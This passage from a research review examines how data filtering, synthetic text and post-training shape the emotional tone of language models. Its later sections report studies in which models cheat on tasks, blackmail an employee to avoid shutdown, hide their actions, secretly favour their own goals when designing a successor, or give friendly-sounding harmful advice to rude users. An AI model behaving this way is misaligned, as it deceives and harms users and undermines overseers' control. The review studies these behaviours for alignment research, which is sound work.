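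The other results fit this explanation. A prompt describing a patient lists symptoms and assigns a role, so it calls for distress. A request to improve a persuasive essay invites emphasis, and a newspaper headline calls for the restrained style of a news report. But different prompts within one genre could also change the tone, and few researchers have checked. Only nine of the 44 studies in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey used more than one prompt, and none of those nine compared the language that different prompts produced.

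Genre also affects which model sounds most human. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) had seven open assistants write conversations, academic introductions, how-to guides, stories and news. The prompts described the situation but gave the models none of the original text to continue. The researchers counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. All the models differed from human writers, but the closest model varied by genre and was not always the largest. These features don't measure emotion, but the result suggests that a single genre is not enough to describe a model's tone.

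A developer's prompts therefore largely determine the tone of the synthetic text in a corpus. Most of the synthetic data described so far consists of explanations, exercises and answers. These are closer to Gemma's replies than to its continuations, so they probably add mostly neutral text. A developer who generated diaries and scenes of quarrels and doctor's visits would add text with a quite different tone.

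### Rephrasing web pages

Rephrasing gives the model a human text to work from, so it might be expected to preserve more of the original emotion. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, applied it to C4 as follows:

1. They took passages of at most 300 tokens, because the rewriting model often dropped information from longer ones.
2. They asked an assistant, Mistral 7B, to paraphrase each passage in one of four styles: simple enough for a toddler, like Wikipedia, in obscure scholarly language, or as questions and answers.
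3. A script removed leftovers such as "Here's a paraphrase" from the output.
4. They trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text.

The prompts opened with a standard sentence describing an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". The rewriting model therefore received an instruction to be polite before each passage, including rants.

An invented complaint shows what an encyclopedic rewrite can do:

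> I have been on hold with you people for TWO HOURS. The boiler died on Friday, my mum is 81 and sleeping in her coat, and your engineer never even rang. You should be ashamed. Never again.

A faithful rewrite might read:

> A customer reported waiting two hours on the phone after a boiler failed on a Friday. The customer's mother, aged 81, was sleeping in a coat, and the engineer had not been in touch. The customer criticised the company and said they would not use it again.

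The rewrite keeps every fact, including the old woman in her coat, and a reader can still tell that the customer is angry. It loses the capitals, the contemptuous "you people", the accusation aimed directly at the reader, and the final two-word sentence. A model trained on the rewrite instead of the original learns how a report describes a furious person, not what a furious person writes after "never even rang". A check that compares only the meaning of the two versions might find nothing wrong.

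Real rewrites are less consistent. In one of Maini and colleagues' examples, a cook writes "I LOVE tomatoes" and, after stirring the mayonnaise, "Done! I love this." The Wikipedia-style version drops both remarks, calls the mayonnaise "a delicious addition to the burger topping", and adds cooking times and a closing summary that begins "In conclusion". In another example, a fashion writer asks whether readers are obsessed with velvet or bored of it. The Wikipedia-style version keeps the question almost unchanged, and the question-and-answer version even keeps the exclamation "Yes, really!". The requested style therefore affects the tone, but the rewriting model often follows it only partly. The Wikipedia-style rewrites that scored well with educational classifiers in the earlier section followed the style more strictly and removed more of the author's voice.

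Maini and colleagues kept the original pages in the mixture so that the new models could handle typos and untidy web text. When they trained 1.3-billion-parameter models only on rewrites, perplexity was clearly worse on many parts of the Pile, including Project Gutenberg's old books and the forum Hacker News. They attribute this to symbols, tags and styles missing from the clean rewrites. Emotional style may be part of what was missing, but perplexity doesn't measure its effect separately.

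Standard benchmarks barely showed the loss. Adding the original pages to Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the average score on general tests from 45.8 to 46.7 but lowered it on specialised tests from 42.7 to 40.8. A developer who looked only at these scores could easily decide to leave the originals out.

When a corpus contains equal amounts of original and paraphrased text, an angry complaint about a boiler stays in it alongside the calm paraphrase. The share of openly angry text falls by about half, but the model can still learn from every angry page. Later recipes also use other styles, such as DatologyAI's summaries, which would probably shorten the complaint to a sentence about poor service.

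### Six generations of generated text

Models increasingly learn from text by earlier models, which may themselves have learned from generated text. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) imitated this process with a small base model, OPT-350M. They fine-tuned it on human writing and had it generate a new dataset of the same size. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the generated dataset, and repeated this until they had six generations. They ran the experiment separately for news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories written for a Reddit forum.

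They measured range and not average tone, in three ways:

- Lexical diversity is the variety of words and short phrases. One measure, distinct-3, is the percentage of three-word sequences in a sample that are different from one another.
- Syntactic diversity is the variety of sentence structures. A parser turns each sentence into a diagram of its grammar, and the score is the average distance between diagrams.
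- Semantic diversity is the average distance in meaning between sentences.

The results for stories were as follows, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Text | Lexical (distinct-3) | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| Generation 1 | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| Generation 6 | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

Most of the lexical loss happened in generation 1, which trained only on human stories. Its narrow vocabulary must therefore come from the small model and the sampling settings, which again included a temperature of 0.7. Training on generated text then lowered distinct-3 by another 5.6 points. Diversity of sentence structure stayed fairly close to the human score in generation 1, then fell by more than half over the five generations that trained on generated stories. Semantic diversity hardly changed.

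Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity declines fastest in creative tasks. Their figures support this for sentence structure but not for vocabulary. Between the first and sixth generations, distinct-3 fell by 13% for stories, 28% for news summaries and 39% for abstracts. Stories had their largest drop earlier, between the human texts and the first generation.

The stories in the study continued to cover different subjects, but their sentences became increasingly similar. People express strong feeling partly through sentence structure, for example by breaking off, repeating themselves or running on without a pause. A model could therefore go on writing about grief and quarrels after losing many of the ways people write when they are grieving or quarrelling. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the study did not measure emotion. It also concerns fine-tuning of a very small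 model, so it provides little evidence of how much a large pretrained model would lose.

Guo and colleagues added a new batch of held-out human stories to each generation's training data, so that about one story in five was human, but diversity still fell almost as fast. In earlier work that they cite, keeping the data from all previous generations also weakened the decline without stopping it. When they removed the 20% of generated stories that a classifier rated least grammatical, diversity fell considerably faster, probably because such filters select for common phrasing. Screening synthetic stories for correct grammar may also remove the most emotional ones.

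The later rephrasing experiments had more encouraging results, but they used a milder procedure. People wrote half of the training text, there was only one generation of synthetic text, and each rewrite started from a different human-written page, not an earlier model's output.

Including human stories in each new training set guarantees that some human anger stays in the training text, though the generated stories still become calmer. Suppose that 10% of human stories are angry, that a single word decides whether a story becomes angry, and that every generation samples at a temperature of 0.7. If no human text is added after the start, the angry share of the generated stories falls to about 4% in the first generation, 1% in the second and 0.2% in the third. If a fifth of each new training set is human, anger can't fall below 2% of the training text, and if half is human, it can't fall below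 5%.

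## What emotional range base models still have

Current base models still write plenty of strongly emotional text, even after developers filter their training data. The best evidence comes from two studies that compare base models with the assistants built on them, one using conversations about failed tasks and the other using short stories.

### Distress before and after post-training

Google's assistant Gemma 3 27B often produces distressed text when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave it unsolvable number puzzles and told it seven times in a row that it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each reply from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (incoherent breakdown). More than 70% of these conversations reached 5 or higher, compared with under 1% for every tested model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

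Soligo and colleagues wanted to know whether this behaviour comes from pretraining or post-training. Base models don't reliably take part in a conversation, so the researchers gave them partly written replies to continue:

1. They took 20 replies in which the Gemma assistant had scored 5 or more, ten about number puzzles and ten about ordinary text questions.
2. They cut each puzzle reply in two places, once after 20 tokens and once where the first emotional words appeared. They cut the text replies only at the emotional words, because an earlier cut led to hardly any emotion.
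3. Claude paraphrased each opening, keeping its meaning and level of emotion, so that Gemma's own phrasing would not bias the comparison.
4. The base and assistant versions of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo 32B each continued every opening 50 times. Claude scored only the new text.

On number puzzles, the three base models behaved similarly, and none had an average frustration score above 1.5. On text questions, the averages ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo. Strong frustration (a score of 5 or more) appeared in 14% of OLMo's continuations, 8% of Gemma's and 5% of Qwen's.

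Post-training made Gemma express more frustration and Qwen and OLMo express less. The difference was clearest when the models continued from the early cut, where the opening was still neutral. Post-trained Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6% of these cases, compared with 2% for base Gemma, while post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did.

The gaps between the base models on text questions are less certain than they look. Each percentage is based on about 500 continuations of only ten openings, so each opening supplies a tenth of the total. If OLMo nearly always continued one opening with distress and Qwen almost never did, that opening alone could produce the whole nine-point difference.

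The evidence about post-training is stronger. A base model and its assistant share the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain why they differ. OLMo's base model expressed the most frustration of the three on text questions, but OLMo became calmer after post-training, while Gemma became more distressed. A little further training can change this behaviour again. Soligo and colleagues trained the Gemma assistant on 280 pairs of puzzle replies to prefer the calm reply over the frustrated one, and its share of strongly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across their tests.

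These results don't rule out an effect of data selection. The three families differ in architecture and training as well as in data, and toxicity classifiers appear in published reports on all three. If similar filters had halved the frustration expressed by all three base models, the models would still score alike. Detecting such an effect would require a model trained on unfiltered text, which the study didn't include. The frustration it measured is also mostly self-reproach over wrong answers, which filters for insults and obscenity are unlikely to remove.

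Another test took replies that had already reached a score of 7 or more and cut them off 200 tokens before the end. Base Gemma continued these with strong distress roughly 38% of the time, compared with 2% for neutral openings. It usually writes calmly on these tasks, but it can express distress when the preceding text does.

### How base models continue short stories

Fiction gives a broader view because a story can involve any emotion. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, took 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, cut each one after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its text, and had models write the rest. A classifier gave every sentence one emotion label. The table shows the approximate percentage of sentences in each group of labels. The last row is 100% minus the other three.

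| Label | Human authors | OLMo 32B base | OLMo 32B after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20 | 47 | 7.5 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21 | 33 | 13 |
| Neutral | 29 | 13 | 45 |
| Everything else | 30 | 7 | 35 |

Base OLMo writes more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, but sadness, warmth and all the remaining emotions together make up only 7% of its sentences, compared with 30% of theirs. The effective number of labels, the measure of variety used earlier for news text, is 3.9 out of a possible 4 for the human authors, 3.2 for the base model and 3.3 for the finished assistant. By this crude measure, the base model and the assistant are about equally narrow, the base model because it writes so much conflict and the assistant because it writes so many neutral sentences.

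Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that base OLMo writes so much conflict because emotionally charged genres are over-represented on the web. Its style also varied six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did, so some of its continuations may have stopped resembling *New Yorker* fiction. Genre matters too, since the older base models that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues tested on news wrote slightly less fear and anger than journalists did.

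Part of the drop in emotion from the base model to the assistant could come from the difference in prompts, because the base model received only the story, while the post-trained versions received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue. However, emotion also fell between the stages of post-training, which all used the same format.

The researchers repeated the test with base and assistant versions of three other models. The table shows the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity, which was about 41% for the human authors.

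| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | about 80 | about 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6 | 38.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.1 | 32.8 |

Every base model wrote more of these emotions than the human authors, and every assistant wrote less. The base models differ from one another by up to 25 points, more than the assistants do. Soligo and colleagues' result for number puzzles therefore doesn't extend to fiction, where base models vary a lot before any post-training. Model size can't fully explain this variation, because OLMo and Qwen both have 32 billion parameters but are about 12 points apart. Their training data may contribute, but so may any other difference between the two models.

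### A map of 171 emotions inside base Gemma

Tests of output depend heavily on the prompt. Another approach is to look at how a model represents emotions internally, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for the assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied their method to Gemma 2 27B before any assistant training:

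1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, without naming the emotion.
2. Gemma processed each story. Hollowell recorded its activations two-thirds of the way through the network, as 4,608 numbers per token, and averaged them from the 50th token onward.
3. For each emotion, Hollowell averaged the results over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.
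4. Hollowell then removed the directions that explained half of the variation in Gemma's activations on 500 unemotional dialogues, since these have little to do with emotion.

If $\bar a_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, the vector before the final cleaning step is

$$v_e = \bar a_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar a_k.$$

This is the difference-of-means method. Every topic appears equally often with every emotion, so the effect of topic largely cancels out, leaving the difference between stories about one emotion and stories about the others.

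A principal component analysis then finds the directions along which the 171 vectors differ most. The first accounts for 26.7% of the variance and runs from emotions such as *terrified* to emotions such as *optimistic*. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, position along this direction correlates with rated valence at r = 0.72. The second accounts for 13.4% of the variance and runs from *serene* to *outraged*, and it correlates with rated arousal at r = 0.67. The figures for Claude are similar. Its first two directions account for about 27% and 14% of the variance, and their correlations with valence and arousal are 0.81 and 0.66.

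The result for arousal is more fragile. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with only the 45 rated emotions, the second direction no longer matched arousal. The correlation repeatedly changed sign in the earlier layers. Hollowell therefore counts valence, but not arousal, as replicated.

Hostile emotions form the tightest group on base Gemma's map of emotions. On average, 95% of a hostile emotion's ten nearest neighbours belong to the same group, compared with 76% across all groups. Whatever filtering Google applied, the model still represents anger and similar emotions as a distinct group. Overall, emotions on the map lie no further towards the pleasant or unpleasant end than human ratings would predict.

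However, the map only shows how Gemma represents emotion in stories written by Claude. Toxicity filters mostly remove obscene and abusive text, which is probably rare in Claude's stories, so the test might miss a gap in the kind of anger that filters remove. The choice of writer affects the result for arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used stories written by two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, to extract vectors from both models. The best correlation with arousal was about 0.2 with one set of stories and above 0.4 with the other, while the best correlations with valence were 0.76 and 0.83.

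Much of the map may also come from vocabulary alone. Before its first layer runs, a model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token. Hollowell built emotion vectors from these lists, ignoring word order and context, and they still correlated with valence at 0.48, though with arousal at only 0.18. A model could presumably learn many of these word associations from fairly unemotional text, so an intact map is weak evidence that emotional writing remained in the training data.

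Base models can do more than associate words. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) trained probes to tell eight emotions apart, both on texts with emotion words and on the stories without them described in the first section. Without emotion words, the probes did 1.1% worse on base Gemma 2 9B, 1.3% worse on base Llama 3 8B and 4.6% worse on the much smaller base Llama 3.2 1B. The drop was slightly larger for each corresponding assistant. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found instead that probes were slightly more accurate after fine-tuning. In both studies, the base model already contained most of the information about emotion.

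### Why an intact map can go with a narrow tone

The difference-of-means method uses 1,200 stories for every emotion, however rare that emotion is in the training data or in the model's own writing. The resulting vectors therefore say nothing about frequency. Suppose that some change in training shifts the model's activations on every text by the same amount $c$, in the direction of calm. The average for each emotion becomes $\bar a_e + c$, the overall average also shifts by $c$, and

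$$(\bar a_e + c) - \Big(\frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar a_k + c\Big) = v_e.$$

The map is exactly the same as before, but the model would probably write more calmly by default.

A second study, Hollowell (2026), *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, partly tests this idea by comparing base and assistant versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. The pattern of similarities between emotions was nearly the same in each base model and its assistant version, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. The correlation with valence rose by an average of 0.056, and the correlation with arousal fell by 0.083. Hollowell had decided in advance to disregard differences below 0.15, but that limit turned out to be stricter than necessary, so the small changes may be real.

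Hollowell also measured how strongly the emotion vectors responded to neutral dialogues. In the 27-billion-parameter model, post-training reduced the response most for vectors related to guilt and wistfulness, such as *regretful* and *nostalgic*, and increased it most for a mixed group that included *resigned*, *docile*, *indifferent* and several kinds of anxiety. The map can't show this kind of change in default tone, but the changes were small, and the two smaller models showed a different pattern.

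Post-training had a much larger effect on what models wrote. In the test with *New Yorker* stories, it cut the share of conflict, surprise and curiosity in Gemma 3 12B's writing from 55% to 33%. Hollowell tested the previous generation of Gemma, so the two results come from different models, but together they suggest that a model's default tone can change a great deal while its map of emotions barely changes. Data selection might have the same effect, but this can't be tested with Hollowell's models because no two of them differ only in their pretraining data.

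Other model families may not behave like Gemma. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) extracted vectors from text that the models generated themselves. Post-training separated the emotions much better in Llama 3.2 3B (the score fell from 0.63 to 0.44, where lower is better) but made no difference in Mistral 7B.

### Whether the vectors track emotions or situations

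In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) objects to the whole method of extracting emotion vectors from stories. People usually describe particular situations with particular emotional words, so a vector extracted from stories about desperation might detect that someone is running out of options. A researcher who starts from a list of human emotions will find directions that correlate with them, even if the model organises its activations around something else, such as how constrained a character is or whether anyone is watching.

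Peiris draws mainly on Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The vector for desperation became more active while the model was failing at a task and less active once it found a way to finish, even a dishonest one. In one case, the vectors for hope and satisfaction became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that these vectors tracked whether the model was stuck or finished. The incorrect proof is not very strong evidence for this, because a person who wrongly believed a proof worked would be satisfied too.

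When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the desperation vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model cheated more often, but its text did not sound desperate. Weakening the calm vector also increased cheating, and the text then had words in capitals and broken-off sentences. Peiris takes this as a sign that the desperation vector represents something other than desperation. On either interpretation, the desperation result shows that a representation can affect what a model does without affecting the tone of its writing.

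Every topic in Hollowell's stories occurs with every emotion, which rules out the simplest version of the objection. But the events in a story still depend on its emotion, and a story about fear usually needs some danger. When Hollowell ran the vectors on ordinary documents, 16 vectors for different kinds of fear responded most strongly to many of the same passages, often ones that mentioned a racing heart. Where they respond most strongly, these vectors seem to detect a physical symptom more than a particular kind of fear.

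Peiris proposes a test that uses episodes in which Claude hid what it was doing. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many learned features without starting from a list of emotions. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while features for concealment were active, they would be missing an important part of what drives the model's behaviour. If the vectors followed the same pattern as those features, the emotional interpretation would gain support.

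If Peiris is right, Hollowell's map shows that base Gemma can distinguish danger from safety and loss from success. A model needs that ability to predict almost any story, including one told in a flat voice. The map would then be even weaker evidence of how much emotion the model expresses.

### Base models that differ only in their data

Nobody seems to have made any of these measurements on base models that differ only in their training data. The closest work is Keeman's exploratory comparison of two base models from different companies. Gemma 2 9B grouped texts slightly more by emotion than by whether they contained emotion words, while Llama 3 8B did the opposite. But the sample was small, and the models differ in far more than their data.

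Researchers could test this properly with existing methods by having Penedo and colleagues' FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models continue the same complaints, diary entries and stories, cut off either before or just after their first emotional words. If educational filtering changes only the default tone, the FineWeb-Edu model should express less emotion than the FineWeb model after neutral openings but about as much after emotional ones. If it also expresses less after emotional openings, the filter has reduced the model's ability to express emotion. The test should use hundreds of openings written by people instead of 20 from Gemma.

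## Adding chosen text instead of removing unwanted text

Besides filtering out unwanted text, developers can add text that shows the behaviour they want. The closest controlled test of this in pretraining, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), is about how AI systems behave and touches only slightly on emotion. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on datasets that differed mainly in what they contained about AI. The web has many stories and articles about machines that deceive or attack people, and the researchers suspected that a model trained on them might do the same when told it is an AI.

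### Four versions of one model

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The four versions were:

- **Unfiltered:** the text as it was.
- **Filtered:** the same text without documents about AI. A keyword list dropped any document with a term such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", and any document that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a word such as "kills". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including much harmless technical writing, and the researchers filled the gap with repeats of other documents.
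- **Misaligned text added:** the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs misbehave.
- **Aligned text added:** the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs face the same temptations and resist them, with an explanation of why.

The synthetic documents imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 dilemmas with two possible answers. In one, the AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The second choice is "misaligned", meaning that it goes against what the developers want. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread to them. The table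 shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer, in percent. The last column shows results on the covered questions when the system prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Version | Base model, covered questions | Base model, held-back questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misaligned text added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
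| Aligned text added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Removing nearly all text about AI lowered the rate on the covered questions by 14 points, while adding 1% of aligned text lowered it by 36 points. Doing both brought it down to 4%, so the filter contributed little once the aligned text was added.

A model that picked letters at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence that it leans towards misbehaviour. It may have had no firm tendency. The 51% for the model with added misaligned text is also weak evidence, especially as the researchers trained only one model per version. The 9% is so far from 50% that neither chance nor the single training run matters much. Adding misaligned text late did the clearest harm. The base model chose the misaligned answer 67% of the time when the text appeared only in midtraining, and 74% when it appeared only in a short extra stage after that.

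### Why one per cent was enough

It may seem odd that 1% of the text could change so many answers. The formula for machine-written text in the section on synthetic textbooks suggests why. Suppose that scenes in which an AI must choose between obedience and its own survival are 1,000 times as common in the added documents as on the web. (The number is invented.) With a machine-written share of 0.01, a model that fitted its data perfectly would continue such a scene in the manner of the added documents with probability

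$$\frac{0.01 \times 1000}{0.01 \times 1000 + 0.99} \approx 0.91.$$

The probability that a text is a document about AI conduct is 1% if its opening is equally common in those documents and in other text. The probability is close to zero if the text opens like a furious letter, because documents about AI conduct hardly ever contain such lines.

A small amount of added text can therefore largely determine how a model writes about that text's subject while barely changing the rest of its writing. The subject can be fairly broad, since the aligned documents worked just as well on the held-back questions. But a developer who wanted a calmer base model in general would need to add far more than 1%. In the first section's example, strongly emotional documents made up 4.3% of the filtered corpus, and adding 1% of calm text would lower that share only to about 4.26%.

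### Personality tests

Tice and colleagues also gave their models TRAIT, a personality test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. This is the part of their study closest to emotion. TRAIT covers the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), as well as Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. One psychopathy question is whether it is all right to destroy someone's business out of revenge. Two answers recommend something peaceful, and the other two recommend hacking or spreading rumours. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it picks one of the two answers that show more of the trait.

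The base models' Big Five scores, including neuroticism, barely differed. The model trained with aligned text scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered model and the one trained with misaligned text, but post-training removed most of these differences. The researchers conclude that their documents probably had a narrow effect on personality.

The filtered model's answers were closer to chance, which on this test is again 50%, and that made it look more psychopathic than the unfiltered model. For example, a model that guesses on half of the questions and picks the ruthless answer on 10% of the others will score 30%, although it is no more ruthless than a model that never guesses and scores 10%. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had little idea of how an AI is supposed to behave, which is plausible because it had read almost nothing about AI. On the dilemmas,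 however, filtering moved the score away from 50%, so guessing can't explain the improvement there.

None of these scores measures the emotion in a model's writing. The researchers only checked which answer letter had the highest probability as the model's next token. All four answers were already written, so the model had no chance to plead, gush or swear. The questions are also about what an AI would do, and a model can pick the composed answer and still write an agitated reply. Gemma's distress, for instance, built up over several rejected answers, which a single multiple-choice question can't reproduce.

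Style alone can change a personality score. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to respond emotionally or rationally and rated the personality that came across. With no personality specified, the emotional style raised perceived agreeableness and lowered conscientiousness and emotional stability. The rational style raised conscientiousness and lowered extraversion and openness. A test like TRAIT, which records only answer letters, can't detect such differences, so two models with the same neuroticism score on it might sound very different in a long reply.

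### Huckleberry Finn with an AI companion

Fiction seems a natural way to teach a disposition, because a story can show what a character feels and does in many situations. Tice and colleagues tried two sets of stories in midtraining, both on top of filtered data. The first set contained 5,219 public-domain works of fiction, rewritten to include a kind AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a happy and steadfast AI companion. The second contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose only name was a special marker and whose conduct followed a list of principles.

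Both sets did much worse on the dilemmas than the targeted documents. The amount of text can't be the reason, since the rewritten fiction came to about 880 million tokens and the targeted documents in midtraining to about 500 million. The researchers offer three other explanations:

1. The targeted documents describe the kinds of situation that the test asks about.
2. Nearly every sentence in them is about what the AI does, while a novel spends most of its words on scenery, plot and other characters. At about 170,000 tokens per work, Huck's companion probably has a small part.
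3. A model of this size may be unable to get from good behaviour on a raft to good behaviour when someone is about to shut it down.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two kinds of text differ in all three respects. The researchers suggest generating stories and documents from the same source material, which would at least rule out the first explanation.

The stories about the unnamed being helped modestly in one case. When told in its prompt that it *was* this being, the model chose the misaligned answer less often than the unfiltered model did. But filtering alone also lowers that rate, so the stories may account for only part of the drop.

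The result provides almost no evidence about emotional register, because the dilemmas would not reveal a change in tone. A model trained on hundreds of novels with a cheerful AI in them might well write more cheerfully when it plays an AI and still make poor choices about its successor.

### How long the effect lasts

All the versions went through the same post-training, first on about 2.2 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. A 25-point difference remained between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned text. Further training on Python code and multiple-choice questions did not undo the effect either. General ability declined modestly, with average benchmark scores 2 to 4 points lower.

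Surprisingly, the model given misaligned text throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered model, with a misalignment rate of 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when the misaligned text came only in midtraining, the rate after post-training was 42%, and nobody has explained why the timing matters.

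Other developers disagree about how long such effects last. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers midtrained a model on the misaligned documents from the same study. The model became less aligned on questions close to the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after post-training for reasoning. It did not carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests, where models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly. Tice and colleagues had not used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, so their post-training may not have been intensive enough to test whether the effect would last.

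Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) got better results in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained models on synthetic documents about the company's "constitution", which describes how its assistant Claude should think and behave. The improvement survived reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Perhaps an added disposition lasts only when later training rewards similar behaviour, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

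Adding text can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned both identically. The models ended up with different values. In a toy example, both learned the same preferences among cheeses, but one treated them as a matter of affordability and the other as a matter of loyalty to American products, depending on which documents each was trained on.

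An emotional tone might be less durable than a choice between two answers. To last, a tone learned in pretraining would have to remain after a change as large as the one post-training caused in the test with *New Yorker* stories.

### Comments inside harmful documents

Another design leaves the unwanted text in place and adds a response to it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept all of a 500-billion-token corpus, including the 5.5% that a safety classifier labeled harmful. They inserted a first-person comment at a random point in each harmful document, and did the same in an equal amount of harmless text. A language model wrote the comments to reflect on the preceding text in light of a set of values. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text. A special marker before each comment shows that the speaker is now the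 assistant.

The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models with the comments throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, in both, or not at all. Another model had no comments and did not learn from the harmful documents. All the models then had the same post-training. The models with comments from the start followed the intended values best and made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others put learning and creativity first. Adding comments only in midtraining did not improve the choices in the dilemmas, but it was enough to make the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

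Minder and colleagues provide better evidence about timing than Tice and colleagues because they matched the text exactly. Tice and colleagues found that adding aligned text late gave most of the benefit, but their models with text throughout pretraining had also seen about ten times as much of it. In the study by Minder and colleagues, the advantage of an early start on the dilemmas grew from about 4 points in a smaller model with less training to 19 in the larger one. The advantage shrank when the style of the post-training conversations did not match the comments.

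Minder and colleagues measured values and safety, not emotion, but their design suits the problem of emotional register unusually well. The model still learns to continue a hateful or despairing post as its author would, and it separately learns how the assistant responds. If a filter deletes the post, the model can't learn either from it. A developer could in principle write the comments to be warm or composed, giving the assistant a steady tone without narrowing the base model's emotional range, though nobody seems to have tried this.

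### Stories that model composure

Sofroniew and colleagues propose something similar in a summary of their work on emotion vectors. Since a model's emotion representations come largely from pretraining, they suggest including text in the pretraining data that shows healthy ways of handling emotion, such as resilience under pressure and warmth with appropriate boundaries. They leave testing this to future work. They also warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression may only teach it to hide what it represents.

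Part of the Anthropic study comes closest to such an experiment. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 short stories, some 30 million tokens, in which an AI shows good "mental health" by setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. The narration describes the AI's inner monologue or how it deals with its emotions. They trained the models on these stories, together with the documents about the constitution, after pretraining and before chat training.

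The main test put the model in a fictional company where it could blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. Compared with the documents alone, adding the stories reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of the stories were about low-stakes situations such as an awkward conversation. The researchers are unsure whether the psychological content matters, because any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well. They don't report measuring whether the models *wrote* more calmly. Less blackmail doesn't necessarily mean calmer writing, since strengthening the desperation vector made Claude cheat more without making its text sound desperate.

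Fiction worked in this study but not in the other one. These stories averaged about 2,500 tokens and focused on the AI's thoughts and conduct, which fits the explanation that novels contain too little text about the AI. But Anthropic's models were also more capable and had been trained on the constitution documents, either of which might explain the difference.

A story can pass on a character's attitude without stating it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment with Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight assistant. The researchers generated dialogues in which one person helps another, either with a spreadsheet or through a hard time such as grief or illness. They then added narration describing the helper's posture and gestures. In one set of 4,000 stories, these details suggested that the helper enjoyed working on spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support. In another set, they suggested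 the reverse. The helper gave good advice in both sets and never mentioned a preference.

After fine-tuning on these stories, the model had to choose between the two kinds of task. It chose spreadsheets 66% of the time if the helpers had seemed to like them, 16% if they had seemed to dislike them, and 43% if the narration was neutral. The model trained on stories in which helpers seemed to like spreadsheets also came to prefer logic puzzles to recommending comforting books and films, although neither appeared in the stories. Narrated feeling can therefore change what a model prefers, but the test again did not measure whether it changes how a reply to a grieving user sounds.

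Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* shows that a model can act harmfully while sounding friendly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helper responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice in a friendly voice. The model then did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users and never with polite ones. We would call that resentment in a person, and a sentiment score would probably miss it.

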